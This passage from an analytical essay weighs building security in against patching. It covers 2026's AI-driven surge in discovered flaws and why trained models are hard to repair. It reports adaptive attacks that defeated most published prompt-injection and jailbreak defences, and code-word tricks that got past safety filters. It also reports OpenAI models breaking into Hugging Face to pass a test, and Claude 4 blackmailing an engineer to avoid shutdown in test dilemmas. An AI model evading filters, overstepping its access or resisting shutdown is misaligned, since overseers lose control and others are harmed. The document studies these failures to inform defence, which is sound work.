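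Security was also retrofitted to the helicopter, which had been flying autonomously for years before DARPA's programme. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* makes the same earthquake comparison as Peterson and colleagues, in a section called "Seismic Security Retrofit". The engineers had to change the architecture, but that is much easier for one helicopter than for an operating system that millions of other programs depend on.

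For both Android and the helicopter, engineers could say exactly what the software must never do. A program must not write past the end of a block of memory, and a camera must not send commands to the flight computer. Not every flaw can be defined this precisely. In *Security Mindset*, elspood describes spending years looking for ways to make it impossible for developers to introduce whole classes of vulnerability, and finding practical ones for only about 80% of the vulnerabilities in web applications.

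### The hundredfold cost of late repair

People who argue for early security often claim that a flaw costs a hundred times more to fix after release than during design. One source is a 1976 chart by Barry Boehm, an engineer at the aerospace company TRW, that showed what it cost to correct errors at different stages of a project. It drew on experience at IBM, GTE and TRW, and the ratio on large projects was about a hundred to one. In *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), Boehm put the ratio for smaller projects at only about four to one to six to one.

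Another version of the claim cites the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". Laurent Bossavit, who investigates folklore in software engineering, traced it through a popular textbook to notes for an IBM training course in 1981 and found no data behind the numbers.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2017) tested whether defects take more effort to fix the longer they remain, using data from 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers on these projects had to record each defect and the time they spent on it. Defects that survived into later phases did not take consistently or substantially more effort to fix than those fixed soon after they were introduced. Menzies and colleagues suggested that the effect might be limited to older ways of developing software or to certain kinds of project.

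This is much better evidence than a chart from the 1970s, but it isn't conclusive for security. The teams were probably more disciplined than most, since they kept such careful records. Also, most defects are local mistakes. Dividing one program into two partitions after release is a different kind of job, and we can't infer much about it from an average over ordinary defects.

The study also measured the developers' effort, but much of the burden of a security flaw falls on other people. Suppose a developer needs four hours to fix a flaw, whether before or after release. If 50,000 customers each spend an hour installing the patch, fixing the flaw after release takes 50,004 hours in total, not counting the harm to customers who are attacked before they install it.

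Only four of those hours fall on the developer, which helps explain why companies keep postponing the work. *Security Mindset* gives the example of the retailer TJX, whose share price soon recovered after it suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines. The post also finds that the best predictor of how many security defects an organisation had was how strongly its leaders supported security work, including through incentives. One company threatened to fire any developer who closed a security defect without fixing it.

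Preventing flaws early doesn't always mean more work for developers, either. Vander Stoep reports that Android's Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than comparable C++ changes, and that the team withdraws medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. The comparison is observational, and teams may choose Rust for different kinds of work. But many of the same programmers write in both languages, so skill alone is less likely to explain the difference.

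So the hundredfold figure is not a sound basis for the argument. But late security repairs can be very expensive for users, and redesigning a finished system can be very expensive for its developer.

### Failures without a second chance

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) argues for early security on the grounds that a superintelligent system that escaped its controls might kill everyone, leaving its developers no second chance. This argument does not depend on the cost of repairs. When ordinary security fails, people lose money or privacy, and occasionally someone dies, but the failure is usually partial and the defenders can try again. Cybersecurity therefore aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, while the safety mechanisms of a superintelligent system would have to stop them all.

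In the same paper, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker claim that every security system eventually fails, and call this the "Fundamental Theorem of Security". Despite the name, it is a generalisation from examples such as picked locks and prison escapes. If it is true, it applies to built-in security as much as to patches. They accept this and conclude that safety engineering can at best delay the problem. They also think a ban on general AI would be unworkable, though they believe narrow systems could provide most of the benefits.

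Delay can still be worth a lot. If a safeguard has a 1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one disaster in 50 years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. If a better design reduces the yearly chance to 0.1%, the chance over 50 years falls to about 5%. The better design is preferable even though both will eventually fail if they run for long enough.

The argument is weaker where it treats failure as all or nothing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and both companies were able to investigate afterwards. Developers have therefore already learned from at least one serious failure of a capable system. This shows that they may get useful warnings before systems become much more capable than people. It doesn't refute Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, whose claim is about those later systems and can't be tested safely.

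Some failures are already irreversible with today's AI systems. Once a thief has copied a model's weights, the developer can't get the copy back, and patching the original won't change the copy. For failures like this, the premise of irreversibility doesn't depend on any forecast about superintelligence.

The premise also makes security by design harder. Engineers learned much of what they know about secure design from failures. *Security Mindset* notes that the software industry tried many wrong solutions to cross-site scripting, the flaw that lets a visitor's text run as code on a website, before it understood the right one. It also predicts that alignment researchers will not get to see several real examples of each kind of failure. If so, they will need good designs more than web developers did, but will have less experience to base them on.

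### Unknown threats and trained networks

Critics can object that nobody can design against a threat that nobody has thought of. The designers of 1970s operating systems could not have planned for prompt injection, and today's designers may be just as unable to foresee the attacks of 2035. *Security Mindset* concedes that developers will probably never be able to list even every category of failure, but still argues that they should plan for as many as they can imagine.

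But designers don't always need to know the attack in advance. The helicopter's Linux partition had no authority over the flight computer, so it didn't matter whether the virus arrived on a USB stick or by a route nobody had considered. Least privilege works the same way. An agent that can't send email won't leak a document by email, however an attacker tricks the model.

This reply works only when designers have correctly identified the routes harm can take. They can miss timing channels, for example, which can carry information between programs that have no permitted connection. Designers therefore also need to plan for repairs, such as how to replace a component if the assumptions behind it turn out to be false.

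A related objection is that developers train neural networks instead of designing them. No engineer decides what each of a model's billions of numbers will do, so there may be no architecture to build security into. For the model itself, this is largely right. Nobody has found an equivalent of Rust that makes it impossible to train a model that follows malicious instructions. Web developers eliminated a class of flaws by giving up a dangerous operation, direct control of memory, but *Security Mindset* doubts that restrictions of this kind would suit most AI research.

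But a developer still chooses the training data and designs most of what surrounds the model, including which tools it can use, which machines hold the weights and whether a test environment has a connection to the internet. The argument for built-in security applies to all of these decisions. It gives much less guidance on how to make the model itself resist attack. The developer has to treat the model the way the helicopter's engineers treated Linux, as a part an attacker may be able to control.

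### Careless rivals and the risk of war

Security work takes time, and a careful developer might lose its lead to a less careful one. In 2017, Duettmann recorded two other reasons to think delay is dangerous. Computers will be more powerful later, so an AI that arrives later might improve itself faster and leave people less time to intervene. And as long as anyone who can build such a system is free to deploy it, someone might cause a catastrophe during each additional year.

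How much weight this deserves depends on how much time security takes and how long the lead is. Android's figures suggest that some built-in protections speed up development, at least once programmers have learned the new language. Other protections, such as sealing every test environment and restricting who can work with the weights, probably slow it down.

A company with weak security may also lose its lead. If it is six months ahead and uses two of those months for security, it is still four months ahead. If it skips that work and a careless rival steals its weights, it loses its lead, and its own speed has helped the rival. Security doesn't fully solve this problem, because rivals can also learn from a model's public answers. A company only a few weeks ahead might also lose its lead by doing the security work, unless its competitors do the same. The 2018 report by Duettmann and colleagues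 proposed research on whether developers could turn a race in capabilities into a race in security, predictability and control.

The 2017 workshop also discussed the more unusual objection that good security might make war more likely. Suppose one country or company is ahead in AI and wants to stop another from catching up. If the runner-up's computers are easy to attack, the leader can sabotage its project without killing anyone, and could use the extra time to work on safety. If the computers are secure, the leader might use bombs instead.

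Some participants replied that hacking the runner-up could itself be destabilising, even if it was better than bombing. The workshop did not reach a consensus.

The objection also assumes that the leader is more careful and that only the runner-up is vulnerable. But both may run the same operating systems and use the same suppliers, so a weakness that lets the leader sabotage its rival could also let the rival steal the leader's model. The victim of a cyberattack may not know whether it is meant to replace a military attack or prepare for one. The argument may have some force in a particular crisis, but it is a poor reason for a developer to leave its own systems open to everyone. The narrower claim that securing AI companies could backfire is better discussed with the protection of model weights.

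### Whether alignment has an attacker

Some people who are optimistic about alignment think security is the wrong framework for it. They argue that an attacker searches for the one input that breaks a system, but a model in training is not trying to defeat its developer. It would try only if the developer had already failed to align it, and until then the developer needs only reliability, which is a lower standard. They see malicious people as a real but separate problem that requires measures such as protecting the weights, not different training methods.

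*Security Mindset* argues almost the opposite. Its author used to tell programmers that security doesn't happen by accident, and says the same of alignment. On this view, a system will fail in any way that nobody has designed it to withstand, and people should expect "total annihilation" from an unaligned system that optimises powerfully enough.

This rule is too strong for machines in general. Most bridges stay up even though their engineers overlooked some of the ways they could fail. The rule is much more plausible when something is searching for failures, as attackers do with software. Whether security is a good model for alignment therefore depends on whether anything searches for failures without an attacker.

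Training repeatedly adjusts a system in whatever direction earns a higher score, and if the score has a loophole, training may find it. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker list several older examples. A system rewarded for riding a bicycle towards a target learned to ride in circles around it, one that played a video game paused it to avoid losing, and one rewarded for possession in football touched the ball repeatedly. In each case, the designers had written a score that didn't measure what they wanted, and the system failed without having hostile aims or being attacked by an outsider.

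In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while looking for a way to pass a test. Nobody had told the models to attack another company, but OpenAI still needed the controls around the test to meet the standard of security.

The optimists are still right that this doesn't make all of alignment a security problem. When training strengthens a habit the developer wants, such as admitting uncertainty, the search helps the developer. A developer who treats every unexpected answer as an attack will waste effort and may misread ordinary mistakes. The security standard fits best where a capable system gains something by finding a gap, such as in its training scores, the tests developers use to judge it, or the barriers around it.

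### The premises that survive

Building security in works for components whose forbidden behaviour engineers can state exactly, but it hasn't yet been shown to work for the inside of a trained model. The evidence does not support the claim that late repairs cost a hundred times as much, though they do burden users, and redesign is difficult. Protections can be impossible to add later, mainly when other people's products depend on the insecure version. The theft of a model's weights is already a real risk and could not be undone. Whether superintelligence also poses a risk of a single unrecoverable failure remains a matter of judgement.

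These premises support a narrower conclusion than the original one, which is that developers should settle early the decisions that would be hardest to reverse, especially what outside products may come to rely on and what an attacker could take or destroy in a single successful attack. They can fix more of the rest later, provided the design limits the damage in the meantime and the fixes reach the people who need them.

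## What decades of patching have shown

Developers who leave some security work for later are relying on patches. Patching works only if fixes reach people's machines before attackers do, and if removing flaws one at a time leaves attackers with noticeably fewer to find. The older evidence on both points is mixed. In 2026, AI made finding flaws much faster, but installing the fixes remained slow.

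### From discovery to installation

Suppose a company sells remote-support software with a memory-safety flaw in its login page, which accepts names longer than the 100 bytes set aside for them. A researcher finds it and reports it privately to the company.

A programmer can probably add a missing check in an afternoon. The company might then need six weeks to look for the same mistake in the rest of the program, make sure the new version works on every system its customers use, and write an announcement. Once the patch is out, each customer has to notice it, test it and find a time when the server can be down. Although some customers will finish that night, others will never install it.

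Releasing a patch also helps attackers. Before the release, an attacker might have had to search a million lines of code for a flaw that might not exist. Afterwards, the attacker can compare the old version with the new one and read only the twenty lines that changed. If one of those lines rejects names longer than 100 bytes, the attacker knows to try a longer name on every server still running the old version.

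The company can't easily prevent this. If it hides the fix among unrelated changes and says little about it, customers won't know that the update is urgent. If the software is open source, attackers may see the fix in the public code before the company announces it.

AI can do the comparison too. Greig (2026), in *Google*, an article for the news site The Record, reports that Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches than to look for new flaws. One of their examples is CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust software that an AI research agent found on its own. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. A customer who installs patches on the first of every month waits about two weeks on average to install each one.

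### Whether finding flaws helps

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla questioned whether finding and fixing flaws made anyone safer. The usual justification was that it is better for honest people to find a flaw than for attackers to find it, and that each fix leaves one flaw fewer. Rescorla pointed out that nobody else might ever have found the flaw, in which case announcing it causes attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

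If an honest researcher finds a flaw first, the attacks start when the company announces it. They increase as word spreads, then decrease as owners install the patch or attackers lose interest. If an attacker finds it first, a small group exploits it in private until someone notices, and then the same public attacks follow. Reporting a flaw therefore reduces the expected number of attacks only if

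p × (private attacks + public attacks) > public attacks,

where p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise find it. For example, if a flaw would lead to 20 private break-ins and 100 public ones, p has to be more than 100 ÷ 120, or about 83%.

The value of p depends on how many flaws there are and how quickly attackers find them. Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, and attackers find 50 a year. The chance that they find a particular flaw in a given year is 50 ÷ 10,000, or 0.5%, which adds up to about 5% over ten years. If the researcher says nothing, the expected number of break-ins over those ten years is about 0.05 × 120 = 6, compared with 100 if the researcher reports the flaw.

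If attackers find 5,000 flaws a year instead, a particular flaw has a 50% chance of discovery each year. If that chance stays the same, the flaw has an 87.5% chance of discovery within three years. Not reporting it then leads to an expected 0.875 × 120 = 105 break-ins, so reporting it is slightly better.

Fixing flaws also does much more good at the higher rate. Removing 50 of the 10,000 flaws at random cuts what attackers find by 0.5%, or one flaw every four years. Removing 5,000 cuts it by half, from 5,000 flaws to 2,500.

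Rescorla didn't know p, but reasoned that if people were using up the supply of flaws in a program, they should find fewer as it aged. Rescorla grouped the flaws in a government database by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Even with the assumptions most favourable to patching, half the flaws lasted about two and a half years or more. The data were also consistent with no decline at all.

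Rescorla also considered what would follow if attackers eventually found every flaw. Reporting would only bring the attacks forward, and most people would rather suffer a break-in later than now. If they value next year's losses 3% less than this year's, reporting is worthwhile only when discovery by an attacker causes at least 12% more harm than an honest announcement. This reasoning doesn't apply to a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, because fixing it helps immediately.

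Readers of the Bugtraq mailing list objected to Rescorla's argument. Whelan (2004), in *Paper announcement*, described a sailor on a leaking ship who stops bailing because the water level isn't going down. The analogy is a fair warning against judging a defence by whether things improve, since they might have become worse without it. But it leaves out Rescorla's main point, that announcing a flaw itself causes attacks. Cramer (2004), replying in the same thread, disputed the claim that flaws are very unlikely to be rediscovered.

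On another mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that the flaws he found were often ones other people were likely to find. Rescorla (2004) replied that how often this happens needed more study. The objection matters because the calculation treats all flaws as equally easy to find. If some are much easier, honest researchers and attackers will tend to find the same ones, and p will be higher for those flaws. The overlap is probably even greater when attackers and defenders search with the same AI models.

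### The old flaws in OpenBSD

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested Rescorla's conclusion with better data on a single system, OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They reasoned that if patching hadn't made even OpenBSD safer, it presumably hadn't helped less careful projects either.

They collected the flaws reported over seven and a half years from May 1998, using OpenBSD's own security page and four public databases. Then they searched old versions of the code by hand to find when each flaw had entered the system. Rescorla's database didn't reliably record this, and could make old flaws look newer than they were.

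A study of OpenBSD counted 140 flaws, of which 87, or 62%, had been in the system since before the study began. Most of the code was old too, with at least 61% of the lines in the last version unchanged since the first. Of the 21 flaws found in the final year and a half of the study, 11 were at least six years old.

Reports of these old flaws did fall, from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. But it took 2.6 years to find half of the flaws reported during the study. By the end, people had found an estimated 67.6% of the old flaws, according to a statistical model. This implies that OpenBSD started with about 129 and still had about 42 after seven and a half years of work by unusually careful developers.

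Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how many people were looking for flaws, or how skilled they were. If half as many people had searched in the second half of the study, reports might have fallen by half without any improvement in the code. But the study also left out the security OpenBSD gained from new protections that made the remaining flaws harder to exploit, such as storing data at unpredictable places in memory.

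*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had estimated a faster decline. The larger data set in the 2006 study showed that the decline started later and was slower. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on Firefox. It found that both became more secure with time, but that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code.

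So patching probably does leave fewer old flaws to find, at least where developers take it seriously. But this took years at the speed people could search, and developers kept adding new code with new flaws.

### The flood of 2026

The search for software flaws sped up in 2026. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) dates the change to April, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, and lists 25 names that people had coined for the resulting flood of flaws. The number of CVEs published that year passed 100,000 on November 13.

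KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) compares two counts of CVEs. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 one afternoon, and the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 the next morning. CVE.ICU's total for all of 2025 was 48,150. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to look for vulnerabilities.

Only a small part of the flood of reported flaws comes directly from Anthropic. By November 9, VulnCheck had credited the company with 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total, including those from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with partners. The rest came from many researchers and companies using their own AI tools, so the flood would probably continue if any one developer withdrew its model. That count also understates what Mythos found, since a flaw in a company's private software doesn't normally get a CVE. Bank of America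 brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws the model had found, according to Hendrix and Faler.

Microsoft set a record in July by fixing 622 flaws in one monthly release. In October it fixed 1,413, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*. Attackers were already using one of those flaws to bypass a Windows security feature.

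Exploitation has also increased. Greig reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by about two thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. Google attributes the increase mainly to attackers quickly exploiting dangerous flaws that already had patches, rather than to a surge in zero-days. However, Google has identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with the help of AI.

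VulnCheck counts exploited flaws differently and finds that they have stayed at about 1.4% of the total. If that share holds, the number of exploited flaws doubles when the total doubles, from about 670 out of 48,150 to about 1,400 out of 100,222.

By July, attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws discovered with AI, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI had so far helped research more than exploitation. The low figure is probably not because the flaws are trivial, since *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they are more likely than other flaws to let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Some were very new in July, and attackers may exploit more of them later.

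### Nine outages in six days

Between November 12 and 17, nine large organisations had serious computer failures. Senator Mark Warner said there was good reason to believe that these were "the unintended consequences of efforts to make our systems safer" (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, 2026). The reported causes only partly support his explanation. The table combines their account with *Incidents in the news* (2026), a list by Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about such failures.

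| Organisation | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email and office software | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Communications, grounding US flights for over four hours | Probably the installation of a new router in Arkansas |
| Workday | Payroll and other services | Backup systems that wrote to live databases |
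| JPMorgan Chase | Bank transfers | A software bug |
| Apple | App Store, iCloud and other services | An internal update |
| National Security Agency | A classified internal network | A patch for flaws in PHP |

Anthropic, United Airlines and Marriott also had outages, but Hochstein found no details of what had gone wrong.

Only the NSA's failure is explicitly linked to fixing vulnerabilities. In October, AI helped uncover serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs websites around the world. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, had not come back up after the patching. Microsoft's fix might have been for security, but the company hadn't explained its purpose.

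Downdetector, a site where people report outages, received 6.4 million reports from the US that week, four times the usual number. But Mark Giles, research director at its parent company, said the timing looked like a coincidence (Gioino, 2026, *'The whole internet screams at once'*). Apart from the pandemic years, the outages Downdetector records in the US and Britain have declined since about 2022. Its data don't include causes, though, so failures from hurried patches could still have increased.

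ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes experts who found the officials' explanation plausible and others who thought nobody had properly explained the outages. The NSA case shows that a hurried security patch can take down an important system. The other eight cases are weak evidence that this has become common.

### Two hundred fixes a month

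A company can reduce the risk of an outage by testing each fix before installing it, but testing takes time. Suppose a hospital's technicians can test 200 fixes a month. They kept up easily when 150 arrived each month, but if 500 now arrive, the backlog grows by 300 a month and reaches 3,600 after a year. A new fix would then wait 18 months (3,600 ÷ 200) to be tested, while attackers may need only four days to exploit the flaw it repairs.

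The technicians could install the other 300 fixes each month without testing them. If one in 200 breaks something, this would cause an average of 1.5 failures a month. In a hospital, those failures might be worse than the risk of attack.

The technicians could also apply the most urgent fixes first instead of taking them in order of arrival. If attackers will exploit 1.4% of the flaws, only seven of each month's 500 fixes are needed, and the technicians have time for many more than that, but they have to guess which seven. If they choose the 200 that look most dangerous and these include six of the seven, they miss one a month, and after a year 12 exploited flaws are still open. KIberblick recommends choosing by actual risk instead of by the severity score that comes with each flaw. This is much better than taking fixes in order, though it depends on how well the technicians predict what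 attackers will do.

Hiring more technicians helps less than one might expect. If the hospital doubles its capacity to 400 fixes a month, the backlog still grows by 100 a month. At 700 fixes a month, the hospital would need 18 months to clear the 3,600 already waiting.

The hospital's network design affects how much the delay matters. If the server behind the public website has no connection to patient records, a late patch for it might lead to a defaced website. If the two are connected, the same delay could expose every patient's file. Least privilege lets technicians safely postpone more fixes, though it doesn't reduce the total number.

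### Patching at its limit, or a pool that defenders can drain

One interpretation of 2026 is that patching has reached its limit. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, told ABC News that people could now detect flaws dramatically better but could not correct them equally faster. His colleague Justin Cappos told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI was not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. If this continues, each new discovery will add to the backlog, and each patch will reveal a flaw that attackers can use against people who haven't installed it.

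Greg Brockman of OpenAI is more hopeful. In *The Defender's Window*, he argues that AI can help defenders find, prioritise and fix old flaws, and could make the internet more secure than it has ever been. He thinks defenders have to act quickly, because downloadable models with hacking abilities are only a few months behind the best ones. OpenAI sells AI tools for this work, and his post recommends several of them.

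Brockman describes asking one of OpenAI's models to check his own website. In about 15 minutes it found 13 problems, including settings that let other people forge emails from him. It then spent an hour fixing them, which involved moving the site to a different hosting service. Nobody else's software depends on his website, so a failed repair would have done little harm. For important systems, he recommends that people continue to review significant changes. AI can shorten their work by writing and testing the patches, but the hospital would still need someone to decide when to restart a machine that patients depend on.

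Supporters of the hopeful interpretation have a good answer to Rescorla. The case against looking for flaws depended on there being too many for defenders to reduce the total by much. If AI can find half of a program's flaws within a year, attackers can use it to find them too, and leaving the flaws alone is no longer safe. Defenders also get a lasting benefit from each discovery, because a flaw stays fixed on every machine that installs the patch. When Schneier (2026) marvelled at the number of new flaws in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, one reader replied that most had probably been there already and that people were now closing them faster than ever.

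How far the supply of flaws can fall depends on how many new ones developers add. Suppose a program starts with 10,000 flaws, and each year its developers remove half of the existing flaws and then add 1,000 new ones. The total falls to 6,000 after one year, 4,000 after two and 3,000 after three. It levels off at 2,000, where the developers remove as many flaws each year as they add. If they add only 100 a year, it levels off at 200. Faster searching helps with the old flaws, but the final level also depends on how the developers write new code, including whether they use memory-safe languages.

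Brockman's plans go beyond patching for this reason. He writes that OpenAI is training models to write more secure code and aims to eliminate some kinds of flaws in new software. He also expects AI to produce mathematical proofs of security that would be impractical for people to write. If that works, AI's main contribution will be to make security by design more practical.

Some machines will never be patched, because their manufacturer has gone out of business or their owner has forgotten about them. Every flaw that becomes public puts these machines at greater risk. Finding and fixing flaws until few remain could therefore make well-maintained systems safer and neglected ones more dangerous, in which case both interpretations would be right, but about different machines.

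### What data would decide

The number of CVEs can't settle the question, because it would rise in either case. A fall would also be ambiguous. Hendrix and Faler report that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs in early November that the flood of patches from AI had peaked. This might mean that the easy flaws in Linux are running out, or that people have stopped reporting duplicates.

More useful measures would be how long important patches take to reach most machines, and how many of the flaws that attackers exploit already had a patch. If attackers mostly use flaws with patches that people haven't installed, as Google's figures suggest, finding more flaws won't help much until people install patches faster. Companies would also have to publish how often security patches cause outages. At present they disclose these outages one at a time, if at all.

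The overlap between independent searches would help show how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 300 flaws in a program, another finds 400, and 120 are on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's flaws, so it may have found about 40% of all the flaws in the program, which gives a total of 1,000. If only 12 were on both lists, the estimate would be 10,000, and Rescorla's pessimism would be more reasonable. The method underestimates the total when some flaws are easier to find than others, and the error could be large if both teams use the same model.

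Ozment and Schechter couldn't tell whether vulnerability reports had declined because OpenBSD was safer or because people were searching less. Researchers can now keep the search effort constant by running the same model with the same budget on the same version of a program every few months, each time after the developers have fixed everything it found before. If it finds fewer flaws each time, fewer of the flaws this model can find remain.

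The researchers would also have to repeat the test with newer models. The US Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing how good generative AI is at attack or defence, so they would first have to agree on a measure. If each new model finds hundreds of flaws that the previous one missed, defenders will have to find and fix a new set with every release, and attackers will be able to start looking for them on the same day.

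## Why a trained model is hard to patch

A software patch usually removes a flaw once people install it, but a trained model has no faulty line of code for a programmer to correct. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted together, and developers can rarely tell which ones to change.

Suppose a model refuses to write malware when asked directly, but complies when the request is in rhyming verse. The developer can train the model further on a thousand requests in verse, each followed by a refusal. Afterwards it may refuse other requests in verse but still comply with requests written as song lyrics, and it may also start refusing requests for harmless poems about computer viruses. Reading the new weights won't reveal any of this, because training may have changed nearly all of them slightly. The developer has to try more requests to find out.

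The developer could instead add a filter that blocks malware in the model's answers, change the instructions the model receives before each conversation, or withdraw the model.

| Repair | What it fixes | What it can break | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Cases like the new examples | Any other behaviour, including earlier repairs | Test situations unlike the examples |
| Filters | Requests and answers the filter recognises | Harmless requests that look similar | Let people who know the filter attack it, and count refusals in ordinary use |
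| Changed instructions | Attacks the new wording anticipates | Tasks where the new wording misleads the model | Let people who know the wording attack it |
| Withdrawal | All misuse of the developer's own service | All legitimate use | Find out whether anyone else has a copy |

Further training can undo earlier repairs. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a method called circuit breaking to train models to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons. The protection quickly stopped working when they trained the same models on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company that trains a model on its own documents could remove a safeguard this way without noticing.

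### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Developers often test a repair on a fixed list of attacks that worked against earlier models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such tests are misleading, because a real attacker will study the defence and change the attack until it works. They re-tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some attacks came from programs that repeatedly revised the wording based on the results, and others came from an online competition with more than 500 participants.

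| Type of defence | Name | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Changed instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Further training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Further training | StruQ | 100% |
| Further training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
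| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the tests differed between defences, but the contrast with the fixed lists of attacks is large. Those standard attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

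Even a 1% success rate is enough for a persistent attacker. If each new wording has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 300 of them has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^300).

The automated attackers had plenty of computing power, which a real attacker might lack. The search against the filters also had access to the filter's confidence score on each attempt, which a real service doesn't have to reveal. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, and did not measure the resources this would take. They still consider filters useful as one layer of defence because filters stop some unsophisticated attackers.

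### Making attacks slower

Making an attack harder is useful if it becomes hard enough to deter most people. Anthropic has tried to do this with filters it calls constitutional classifiers. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the developer writes rules for what is permitted and forbidden, uses them to generate example conversations, and trains the filters on those conversations. When a new threat appears, the developer can revise the rules and retrain the filters without changing the main model, so the filters are much easier to repair than the model they protect.

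The first version had one filter for the user's request and another for the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past these filters. For example, they could get the model to answer in code words, which looked harmless to a filter that had not seen the request. The newer filters read the request and the answer together.

Anthropic paid people to attack several versions. They tried to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

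Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts against the older design. Four of these worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts against the newest version. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and nothing that worked on all eight questions.

This is encouraging, but the numbers are too small to show how much the filters improved. At the older design's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. If vulnerabilities turn up independently, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The result also depends on who the testers are, a complaint Anderson made about tiger teams in 1972. Nobody in the paid programme found a method for getting all eight questions answered despite an intermediate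 version of the filters, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The reductions in refusals and extra computing power are clearer. The original filters refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to the cost of running the model. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest version flagged 0.05%. On a service with 10 million requests a day, those rates would mean 5,000 refusals instead of 38,000. The newest version also needed 3.5% as much extra computing power as the older design.

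Most of the saving comes from a probe, a calculation on the model's internal activity that takes very little compute. The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger filter, which reads the text. Together they stopped more attacks than either did alone, partly because they tended to make different mistakes. Two filters that both read the text gave the same result more often, so adding a second one helped less. In this case, the developer could measure how independent the layers of defence were.

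A filter can also make a successful attack less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two evasive styles of questioning to Claude Opus 4, its score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 32% with one style and to 49% with the other. An attacker who has to hide everything from the filter may therefore get worse help. The gap between the two scores suggests that some evasive styles degrade the model's answers much less than others, and attackers will look for those.

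These results don't contradict those of Nasr and colleagues, who asked whether an attack would eventually succeed. Thirty hours of work may stop a curious teenager, but a well-funded group could easily pay for it. Human hours are also becoming a poor measure of difficulty because attackers can have AI do more of the searching.

### Training to the test

Further training is the only one of these repairs meant to change what the model is inclined to do. In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which a model about to be shut down could blackmail an engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to repair this.

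They first had to work out whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or had left a gap. After a series of experiments, they concluded that it was mostly a gap. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. Given tools and a dramatic plot, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned earlier from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. A programmer, by contrast, can usually find a missing length check by reading the code.

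The obvious fix, training the model on dilemmas much like those in the test, reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15% with about 10,000 examples of good behaviour. When the examples also included the model's reasons for declining to misbehave, the rate fell to about 3%, and a data set nearly three times as large lowered it to about 1%.

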